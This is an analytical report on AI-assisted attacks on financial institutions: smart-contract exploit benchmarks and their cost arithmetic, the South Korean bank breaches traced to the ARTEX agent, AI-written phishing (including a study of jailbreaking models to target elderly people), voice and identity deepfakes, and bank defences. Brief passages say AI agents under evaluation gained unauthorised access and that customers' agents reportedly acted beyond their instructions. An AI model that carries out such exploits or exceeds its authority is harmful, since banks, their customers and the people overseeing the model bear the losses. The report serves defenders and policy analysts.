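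The researchers tested part of this idea on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

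An unreliable model is less of a problem in such mass attacks than in most uses of AI. If 10% of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attacks with low success rates can still pay if the attacker targets enough victims.

The tests of 2026 have made one of Carlini and colleagues' conclusions out of date, so large banks can no longer rely on it. In May 2025 the researchers thought language models were unlikely to help sophisticated groups steal millions from a single victim, because the models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

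### Smart contracts

Researchers can measure how much an exploit of a smart contract would earn, which nobody can do exactly for most software. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules without human approval. A flaw in the rules can let a stranger withdraw other people's money. In November 2025 a thief used a rounding error in Balancer, a crypto trading application, to take more than $120 million. To measure what an attack would earn, researchers can run it on a copy of the blockchain as it stood on a given day and count the simulated takings.

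Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built A1, an agent that reads a smart contract's code and current state, writes an attack, runs it on a copy of the blockchain and checks whether it made money. If not, it uses the error messages to try again, up to five times. They tested it with six models on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. A1 produced a profitable or nearly profitable exploit for 26 of them, worth $9.33 million in all, though one contract accounted for $8.59 million.

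The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59 per run. Google's Gemini Flash succeeded in 15% at $0.03 per run. Gemini Flash was about thirty times cheaper per success, but it solved only 8 of the 36 contracts, while o3-pro solved 23. A thief who wants the most valuable flaws would still have reason to pay for the better model.

All of these contracts had a known flaw, whereas a real thief has to scan many sound contracts to find a bad one. Gervais and Zhou therefore calculated how much a flaw must be worth before the search pays. They assumed that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw (*r* = 0.001) and that a scan costs *c* = $3. Attackers and defenders use the same tool, so each side gets to the flaw first half the time. The attacker then takes the contract's full value *V*, and the defender receives a bounty of 10% of it (*s* = 0.1).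 The two sides break even at different values:

Attacker: *r* × *V* / 2 = *c*, so *V* = 2*c*/*r* = $6,000

Defender: *r* × *s* × *V* / 2 = *c*, so *V* = 2*c*/(*r* × *s*) = $60,000

Finding one flaw takes 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000. An attacker who steals $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a defender who collects a $10,000 bounty can pay for only 3,300, so over time the attacker can search far more contracts.

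The tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed 10% bounty, so it applies to outside researchers who hunt for rewards. A contract's owner stands to lose the contract's full value and has to scan only their own code, so the owner's break-even point is no higher than the attacker's. The formula also assumes that a scan never misses a flaw and that laundering stolen money costs nothing, so *f* and *k* in the general condition are both zero.

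### Scanning contracts with no known flaws

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested how well AI models could find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. They built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working exploits for 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulation. Some of those thefts may have been in the models' training data. On contracts that thieves exploited after that data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million in simulation, with two contracts accounting for 92% of the value.

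Xiao and colleagues then ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each contract held or traded against at least $1,000 of cryptocurrency. Each model found two new flaws, and the exploits were worth $3,694. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's reward also credited it to them. In the other, anyone could claim fees that belonged to someone else. A real thief independently found the second flaw four days later and took about $1,000.

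GPT-5's scan of 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws, a rate of 0.07%, which is close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou had assumed. The profit was $218, or $109 per flaw. Losing 6% of the proceeds to laundering would have wiped out that profit, as would paying a programmer $218 for an hour's work. The study shows that such a search could roughly cover its computing costs in autumn 2025, but not that it could provide a good income.

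Costs were falling quickly, however. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%, so the same budget bought roughly 3.4 times as many exploits. An attacker could also save money by skipping contracts that were unlikely to have a flaw, since most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing.

### The 2026 results

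Cheng and colleagues updated SCONE-bench in May 2026 with 12 smart contracts that thieves had exploited since the start of the year. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5.

That growth rate is a poor guide to future thefts. Xiao and colleagues had found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and hardly on how complex the flaw was. A single contract holding a lot of money can therefore change the whole trend, especially as the 2026 set has only 12 contracts. One model has now solved every case, which is a more solid result.

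Huang and colleagues tested more models on a larger set of cases, including 200 past thefts for which the models had to write exploits. In simulation, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at $2.39 per case, so all 200 cost less than $500. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took only $10.7 million at $14.92 per case. DeepSeek, a cheap open-weight model, thus came close to the best result, unlike such models in AISI's tests of long network attacks.

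However, Huang and colleagues told the agents the type of flaw and the function that contained it. When agents had to find both for themselves, the best one succeeded in only 37.5% of cases. On thefts too recent to be in the training data, scores were also 12 to 16 points lower for finding flaws, but only 2 to 6 points lower for writing exploits. Finding the flaw was apparently harder for a thief to automate than writing the exploit.

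*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reported weaker results in March. It tested 26 combinations of models and tools on 22 recent real-world incidents. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent turned any of them into a working exploit. On an older set of contracts, hints from humans raised exploit scores from 62.5% to 95.8%. Mythos Preview scored 12 out of 12 two months later, so the failure to produce exploits in March was not a lasting limit of AI. The March results do suggest that performance depends heavily on the model, the tools and how much the agent knows at the start.

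### From smart contracts to banks

Smart contracts are close to an ideal target for an AI agent. Their code and balance are often public, and anyone can send them instructions at any hour. The agent can test the attack on an exact copy of the contract until it works, and a single transaction is often enough to take the money. In the break-even condition, the agent can see *L* in advance, *k* is close to zero, and the agent can check its chance of success before it risks anything.

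Unlike with a smart contract, an attacker cannot copy a bank's payment system to practise on, and has to get into the network before seeing most of the software. Even after the attacker sends forged payments, other banks can stop them, as they stopped most of those in the Bangladesh Bank case. The amounts that AI models stole from smart contracts in simulations therefore don't indicate how much the same models could steal from a bank.

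The falling price of searching code carries over better to banks. Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to use agents to search any software that could lead to valuable assets, including forgotten login libraries and obscure logging services. They expect attackers to start with open-source code, which is as easy to read as a smart contract and which banks use heavily. Banks' private programs are better protected, but that protection shrinks as models get better at working out what a program does without its source code.

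The results apply directly to crypto platforms, but they cover only part of the risk. Gervais and Zhou left out thefts that need a private key (the secret code that controls an account), and Xiao and colleagues left out stolen keys and deception of staff. A platform whose smart contracts have no flaws can still lose its customers' money if an employee gives away a key.

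## What have AI-assisted attacks on financial institutions done so far?

Attackers using AI have stolen customer data from banks in South Korea and Latin America, and have made Indian payment systems send money without proper approval. Authorities have disclosed losses far below the $81 million taken from Bangladesh Bank. The evidence is strongest for South Korea, where the attacker was apparently inexperienced, used cheap models and got in through poorly protected systems for staff and loan brokers.

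### Early cases

AI companies were well placed to document such attacks early because they can read what their users type. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes case studies of criminals who used coding agents to extort money from more victims, and of a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nearly all the attack tactics in MITRE's catalogue. In November 2025 the company described a Chinese campaign in which AI did about 80% of the work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the hackers did little besides telling Claude to continue and questioning results that looked odd.

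That winter, a single attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code for most of the remote hacking. The victims were not banks, but the case is a useful comparison for South Korea, where one person may also have attacked many institutions with AI agents.

### How the attacker got into South Korean banks

The first Korean leak came to light on 30 September 2026. Within a week, officials had counted at least seven affected institutions and 68,000 affected people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Almost all of these people were affected by breaches at two banks. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) says Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people and Shinhan Bank one affecting 25,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and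 Hana Bank 89. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which would help a fraudster pose as a lender.

The main evidence of AI use comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the American security firm published on 7 October. CrowdStrike traced the attacks it examined to a server running ARTEX, an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in networks and tries to exploit them. A Chinese security engineer had released ARTEX earlier in the year, officially for study and local testing only, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). ARTEX has to connect to a separate language model.

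The attacker had carelessly left folders on two servers open to anyone on the internet. Coker reports that the folders contained ARTEX settings, Claude Code session histories and memory files, and a Chinese-language prompt that told the model how to test its targets. Investigators seldom get such direct evidence of how an attacker worked.

ARTEX ran mainly on the model DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 in some Claude Code sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, says it is unclear which model ran the other sessions. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its files alone do not show that Claude did the hacking.

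In AISI's tests, earlier DeepSeek and GLM models could not complete a long attack on a simulated corporate network. The Korean attacker apparently did not need such an attack, because customer data was accessible from internet-facing systems. The attacker got in through a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications at one bank, and through a mobile system that employees use for work at another. Hana Bank's breach involved a sales-support system.

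In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) interviewed Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks. Asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." He said the AI tools found flaws in websites and carried out SQL injection, which exploits weaknesses in how a website communicates with its database.

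That answer fits the technical work better than the whole operation. A person set the goals, managed the servers, worked with Claude Code and looked for somewhere to sell the data. The Russian site SecurityLab also notes that the logs do not prove that ARTEX carried out every stage of every break-in alone.

By 8 October, Korean regulators had inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 (23.4%), according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The common problems were ordinary ones, such as missing patches, poor oversight of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak checks on who could use external systems. Meyers said that banks that tested only their central banking system had left their employee systems exposed.

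### The attacker's motive and identity

Reports differ on whether the attacker planned to make money. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker and financially motivated, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, BleepingComputer reported that the attacker had no specific plan to profit from the stolen data.

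Both accounts rely on the same files, in which the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups trade in it. The attacker therefore probably wanted money but had not worked out how to get it, whereas the Bangladesh Bank thieves had arranged accounts for the money well in advance. CrowdStrike based its confidence on the Chinese-made tool and the Chinese-language prompts, which support its judgement about the attacker's language much better than its judgement about motive. The stronger evidence of motive is the attacker's questions about where to sell the data.

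The attacker also had Claude Code write a résumé describing a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at South China University of Technology and lived in Maoming, Guangdong province. But Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

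South Korean authorities had not identified anyone responsible by 8 October, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). Police had found 28 IP addresses linked to the attacks, but the attacker had used most of them to hide the real source. Police had not established whether the attacker was one person or an organised group. On 9 October, they expanded their team from 28 to 43 investigators, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, according to *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (Jhoo, 2026).

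### Later findings in South Korea

By 14 October the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, had counted 16 firms hit by suspected AI-driven attacks, with about 100,000 records exposed. By 5 November it had counted 40 data leaks at 37 firms since the end of September. These leaks exposed more than 470,000 records, and thieves took about 1 billion won ($745,000), according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The money belonged to smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses, and their customers lost no money.

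The November figures include all data leaks that firms reported, so they do not measure the damage from AI. It is also unclear whether the person who stole the Shinhan data stole the 1 billion won. Someone who had to ask where to sell customer records might have had trouble moving that much money out of several firms.

Official statements also conflict on what leaked. In October, regulators said the exposed data included names and resident registration numbers, and Shinhan reported that its customers' names were exposed. In November, the FSC said the data did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. The FSC is probably wrong about names, at least for Shinhan, because the bank made a specific statement about its own customers.

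On 9 November the state-run Financial Security Institute, which assesses the security of Korean financial firms, detected a break-in to its assessment system. The attackers may have obtained information that firms had submitted about their own security, which could help them choose their next targets. The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) mentions no link to AI.

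### CyberCartel in Latin America

CyberCartel is a hacking group that has targeted Latin American businesses since at least 2012. In October 2026 the security start-up Straiker reported that the group had used AI agents, including Claude and Grok, in attacks on more than 400 institutions. According to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the targets included banks and mobile payment apps. The attackers stole passwords and customer data, and the agents got into individuals' bank accounts with little human input.

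Tom's Hardware describes the 400 institutions both as targets and as victims of the group's data theft. The number of successful break-ins may be lower than 400, because an automated campaign can try hundreds of organisations and get into only some of them.

Unlike the Korean attacker, CyberCartel had years of experience before it used AI. Straiker found that AI let the group attack more businesses, and do so faster than human hackers could. An experienced gang may also gain more from stolen data than a beginner would, because it is more likely to know how to make money from passwords.

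### Altered records and unauthorised payments in India

AI-assisted attackers have taken money from banks and other financial firms in India through unauthorised transactions. CERT-In, the country's computer emergency response team, issued an advisory about the transactions in mid-November 2026. The attacks also affected technology companies that support government-linked payments or handle payouts to vendors and partners, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

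The attackers changed business records or the rules about who approves what, then let the normal payment process run. If a supplier's details are false, for example, the system can pay the wrong person while every later step looks correct. The Bangladesh Bank thieves had to tamper with records to hide their orders, but in the Indian cases the payments raised no alert.

CERT-In found gaps in independent verification, reconciliation and the review of changes to business records. All three are ordinary payment controls that do not depend on recognising AI. If a second person confirms each change to a payee's details through a separate channel, the firm can stop a payment based on a false change, whether a person or an AI made it.

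In another advisory, CERT-In said that AI agents had cut the time between first entry and final harm "from days to a few hours" in a campaign against Indian targets. Several agents worked in parallel, for hours or days at a time. The Bangladesh Bank thieves were inside the bank's network for about eleven months before they sent their payment orders, which gave the bank many chances to notice them. When an attack takes only a few hours, a bank that reconciles its accounts daily may find the theft only after the money has gone.

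India's cybercrime coordination centre, I4C, reported that attackers had targeted banks, other lenders and fintech companies. The unauthorised transactions totalled several crore rupees (one crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000). The attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured internet-facing servers. I4C said they moved the money out through disbursement systems and their programming interfaces (APIs), while CERT-In's November advisory describes misuse of business applications rather than direct attacks on payment interfaces. The two agencies may be describing different incidents, or attackers may have used both methods.

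The public evidence of AI use is weaker in these cases than in South Korea. CERT-In has described in detail how AI agents searched for exposed systems, modified exploits and changed tactics after a failed attempt, but that description comes from a separate investigation across business, government, academic and other networks. The agency has blamed a group it calls Crafty Falcon for using ARTEX and similar tools in a wave of AI-driven attacks on financial firms. It has not said who carried out the altered-records thefts, how much money was stolen or who received it.

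### Did AI or weak security make the difference?

Meyers told reporters that the Korean case was significant because AI had let one person attack many organisations in a very short time. The main objection is that any competent attacker could have got in without AI. Criminals have used SQL injection for decades, and automated tools for finding such flaws long predate today's AI agents. Before ARTEX came out, Korean regulators had already called for better security after earlier incidents, including a massive breach at Lotte Card in 2025. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, also attributes the break-ins to failures of ordinary security.

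The number of victims suggests AI made a difference. Korean financial firms had reported only 18 suspected overseas hacking attacks since 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). In autumn 2026 they reported 40 data leaks in about five weeks. Many of the weaknesses had probably existed for months or years, so weak security alone does not explain why so many leaks came at once.

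This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of incident. Some of the 40 leaks may have been unrelated to ARTEX. Firms also searched their systems much harder once the first breaches became public, so they may have found leaks they would otherwise have missed.

AI and weak security also make each other worse. A simple model of an attacker's number of victims is

victims = *N* × *w* × *q*

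where *N* is the number of firms the attacker examines, *w* is the share of them with a usable weakness, and *q* is the chance that the attacker finds and exploits it. AI raises *N*, and for an unskilled attacker it also raises *q*. The firms control *w*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *w* is 20% and *q* is 50%. An attacker who examines 10 firms by hand would break into one, while an attacker whose agents examine 400 would break into 40. If the firms repair most of their weaknesses and *w* falls to 2%, the attacker with agents would break into four.

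A skilled person could therefore probably have broken into any one of the Korean systems without AI, but a beginner would have been unlikely to break into so many in about two weeks. Fixing basic weaknesses would still have prevented much of the damage. But it has become less safe to leave a minor system unprotected because no attacker seems likely to spend time on it.

The Indian thefts are harder to judge. To alter the right record, an attacker has to understand how a company approves payments, which takes more than finding a flaw in a website. If AI agents worked that out within hours, they did part of the preparation that took the Bangladesh Bank thieves months. But an insider could have supplied that knowledge, and CERT-In has not identified the attackers.

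### How can anyone tell that an attacker used AI?

Nobody knows what share of attacks on financial institutions involves AI. Attackers do not report their tools, and a victim usually sees only the commands that reach its systems. A person, an ordinary script and an AI agent can all send the same command. High speed and many simultaneous actions suggest automation, but not necessarily a language model.

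Finding a known AI tool in an attack is better evidence that AI was used, but it does not identify the attacker. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a different group that also used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model. ARTEX's developer made the project closed-source after the Korean attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Versions that others built from its code are still available in English and Korean, so the number of possible users keeps growing.

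CERT-In has found that AI agents under research and evaluation have also gained unauthorised access, so proof that an AI agent broke in does not establish that a crime took place.

AI companies have better evidence because they can see what each user asked for. Anthropic studied 13,873 actions from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of users it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56%, which suggests that the misuse Anthropic catches is becoming more serious.

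The study cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are, because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its products, and careful attackers may never be caught. The high-risk share could rise if Anthropic got better at spotting dangerous users or concentrated on them, even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. The accounts cover misuse in general, so the figures don't include a separate rate for banks.

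Some attackers avoid this kind of monitoring altogether. The North Korean state group Kimsuky runs language models offline and uses generative AI to write phishing documents aimed at crypto and fintech firms, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). No AI company can read the offline sessions or ban the user. The Korean attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which can also make it harder for a model's maker to identify users.

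Industry-wide totals do not help much either. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that intrusions in which a human attacker operates inside the network had risen 43% at financial institutions worldwide over two years, but that figure does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not.

The known cases could lead us to underestimate or overestimate how much AI has helped attackers. They leave out attackers who hide their tools well, who may be the most capable. But a bank that has neglected its patches may prefer to blame an unprecedented AI attack, and security firms that sell products against such attacks have an incentive to exaggerate them. The Korean case is more convincing than most because CrowdStrike recovered the attacker's own session files.

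## How does AI change fraud against bank customers and staff?

A fraudster who can persuade a customer or an employee to send money does not need to break into the bank. AI makes this easier and more convincing because it can imitate the writing, voice, face or identity documents of someone the victim trusts. This weakens every check that relies on one person recognising another. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, says British victims lost 19% more in 2025 than in 2024 through payments that fraudsters tricked them into making. Nobody has measured how much of that increase AI caused.

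### Personalised phishing

Personalised phishing used to be slow because a fraudster had to research each victim's employer, colleagues and current projects. A language model can do that research in minutes and write the message without the spelling mistakes that many people have learned to look for.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested AI-written phishing emails on volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 people into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email, and counted who clicked the link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of their group to click. Emails that human experts had personalised and emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself each got 54%, and AI emails that a person had corrected got 56%.

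Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. But the gap between generic and personalised emails is too large to be chance. The AI system apparently matched the experts with much less human work.

Later studies suggest that personalisation matters more than AI authorship alone. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked. These emails followed templates and were not tailored to each person. Meta AI wrote one that deceived recipients, although the request stated a malicious purpose. For comparison, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports on more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails sent to employees during 2024, and one of its templates fooled 10.3% of recipients. Those emails were not necessarily AI-written.

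Two studies from 2026 are weaker evidence of behaviour, because neither sent emails to unsuspecting targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* asked people to rate AI-written and real phishing emails, since testing the AI emails on their intended targets raised ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* told participants that the messages were simulated and AI-generated. People who know they are judging phishing emails may be more careful than an employee with a full inbox. The small 2024 experiment remains the clearest measurement of clicks, but it used models far weaker than today's.

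### Cloned voices and the Arup video call

Voice-cloning software can copy a voice from a short recording and use it to speak any text. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

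A fraudster can use a cloned voice to pose as a customer when calling the bank, or as a colleague when calling a bank employee. Fraudsters also call customers and pose as the bank. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists about 4,700 account takeovers with losses of $359.7 million and includes a warning about criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. The FBI does not say how many of the takeovers involved AI.

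Fake video can be just as misleading. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million). Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had probably prepared the video in advance from existing footage.

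The employee checked the request only by looking and listening on a call that the fraudsters had set up. The fraud was discovered when the employee later contacted head office. If the employee had phoned the real chief financial officer on a number from the company directory before the first transfer, the fraud would almost certainly have failed.

Requiring a second person to approve the payment would probably have worked too, if that person had confirmed the request separately rather than joining the same video call. A daily limit on payments to new accounts would have reduced the loss. An unexpected question might have exposed a prepared video, but this test is weaker now that software can change a speaker's face and voice live.

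Fraudsters also use false voices and faces in online job interviews. Victims reported losing almost $13 million to AI-related employment scams in 2025, but the FBI says fake applicants generally seem to want access to private computer networks. A bank that hires such an applicant gives them a genuine login, whereas the Bangladesh Bank thieves, who only pretended to apply for a job, needed someone to open their résumé.

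### False identities at account opening

To open an account online, a customer usually photographs an identity document and records a short video of their face. Software checks whether the document looks genuine and whether the face in the video matches the photo on the document. The customer may also have to turn their head to show that a live person is present.

AI can generate the document, the face and the movement that an identity check asks for. In a "selfie injection", the fraudster feeds a fake video into the app in place of the camera's picture, so there is no mask or screen in front of the camera for the software to detect. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection products, describe deepfakes and selfie injections in a foreword to UK Finance's report, but they do not say how often either succeeds. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that account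 takeover and identity fraud pushed filings to Britain's National Fraud Database above 220,000 in the first half of 2026, a first-half record, though that total includes fraud committed without AI.

People who attack banks directly also use false accounts, as the thieves did in the Bangladesh Bank theft. If AI makes such accounts cheaper, more thefts become worthwhile.

The chip in a modern passport is much harder to fake than a photograph of the passport. It holds the owner's details and picture, digitally signed by the issuing state, and many phones can read it. An image generator cannot produce that signature. The bank still has to check that the person holding the passport is its owner. Customers without a suitable passport or phone need another way to open an account, such as visiting a branch.

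### How much money is lost

The table lists losses reported by victims or banks separately from estimates and forecasts. The figures for early 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The wider American estimate is from the Consumer Federation of America, quoted in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The forecast is from *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* (Wagman, 2026), an opinion piece by a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority.

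| Losses | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK payment fraud, 2025 | £1.28 billion | Reported by financial firms |
| UK payment fraud, January–June 2026 | £659.5 million | Reported by financial firms |
| US internet crime, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Reported by victims |
| Part of the US total linked to AI | $893 million | Reported by victims |
| US online crime including unreported cases, 2025 | $148 billion | Estimate based on FBI data |
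| AI-enabled fraud in the coming years | "trillions" | Forecast with no stated method |

British fraud losses are shifting from payments made by someone other than the victim (unauthorised fraud) to payments the victim is persuaded to make (authorised fraud). Unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025 and by a further 2% in the first half of 2026. Authorised fraud rose to £576.4 million in 2025 and reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) quotes UK Finance as saying that AI has lowered the barrier to entry for criminals.

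Losses from fraudsters who posed as a chief executive, the scam popularly associated with deepfakes, fell to £5.6 million in 2025. Losses from those who posed as police or bank staff also fell, to £55.5 million. UK Finance suggests this is partly because banks can compare the name on an account with the person the customer means to pay. That check does not help when a customer believes a fake investment is real and means to pay the account holder. Investment scams took a record £221.5 million.

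AI may matter more in long conversations with victims than in a single fake call. The FBI says investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that each look different, and to make videos in which celebrities seem to endorse a scheme. Investment scams accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses in its 2025 data. AI-related losses from fraud in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to get a company to pay them were only $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that type of fraud. Some of the British increase may come from older scams, since banks record an investment scam when they confirm it, sometimes years after it began.

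The FBI's figure of $893 million is probably too low. It covers only complaints that mention AI, according to the news site PPC Land, and many victims do not know what the fraudster used. The figure does not show a trend, because the FBI had no such category in earlier years. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, but this is hardly separate evidence, because it is almost exactly seven times the FBI's figure and the federation's total is also seven times the FBI's. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that systematic data on how often harms such as AI-generated scams occur, and how severe they are, remain limited.

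### Customers' own AI agents

A newer problem, which became public in October 2026, involves customers who give an AI agent their username and password so that it can check balances, pay bills or move savings. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that large American banks had detected such agents inside customer accounts, and that some seemed to act independently of the customer's instructions or contacted call centres.

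Her sources were anonymous. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). There is stronger evidence that agents are used in accounts than that they exceed their instructions.

Suppose a bank receives a correct password and a request to send $5,000 to a new account. The customer may have typed the request, or an AI agent may have sent it after following or misunderstanding the customer's instructions. A thief may also have stolen the password and be using the same brand of agent. These cases look much the same to the bank, and one executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent.

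Banks object to customers sharing passwords with AI agents partly because a password lets the agent do anything the customer can. With a password, the customer cannot let the agent see the balance without also letting it make payments, or limit how much it can pay. Password sharing also makes liability harder to settle, because the bank has no record of what the customer told the agent to do.

Several banks have responded by restricting AI agents' access to accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can still share read-only data through approved providers. Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable, and wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would keep outside agents out until its own protective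 tools are ready, and Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them, according to Mills's sources.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle cash to an account that pays more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, almost half of the three banks' combined earnings. The security concern is still reasonable, but it does not justify a permanent ban. A bank could solve much of the problem by giving each agent its own login, with a spending limit that the customer sets and can cancel.

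### Defences and what they cost honest customers

British banks have a direct financial reason to stop authorised fraud, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse eligible victims, normally up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. An independent review found that Britain's policies on these scams reduced fraud losses in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). UK Finance reported higher losses over roughly the same period, but its figures also cover international payments and larger companies, and losses might have risen more without the rules.

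A call-back is the simplest defence against an imitated voice or face. The employee or customer ends the conversation and phones the person or the bank on a number they already had. This takes a few minutes, or longer if the real person is asleep or travelling. A call-back fails if the victim uses a number the fraudster supplied.

Payment delays give victims time to reconsider and banks time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. But a delay may make an honest customer miss a deadline for a house purchase or leave a supplier unpaid. Delays also work less well against investment scams, because victims may keep believing in the scheme for months.

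Device-bound keys, such as passkeys, protect the login. The customer's phone or computer holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the bank. The key works only with the bank's real website, so a fake site cannot collect an answer that the real one would accept. A one-time passcode is weaker because a customer can read it out over the phone, and UK Finance says criminals persuade many customers to do so.

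A device-bound key is also harder than a password to give to an AI agent, though an agent running on the customer's own unlocked device might still be able to use it. Customers who lose the device may be locked out for days if the bank makes recovery hard, but if recovery is easy, a fraudster with a cloned voice can pretend to be a customer who has lost a phone. The key also gives no protection when the real customer logs in and pays a fraudster.

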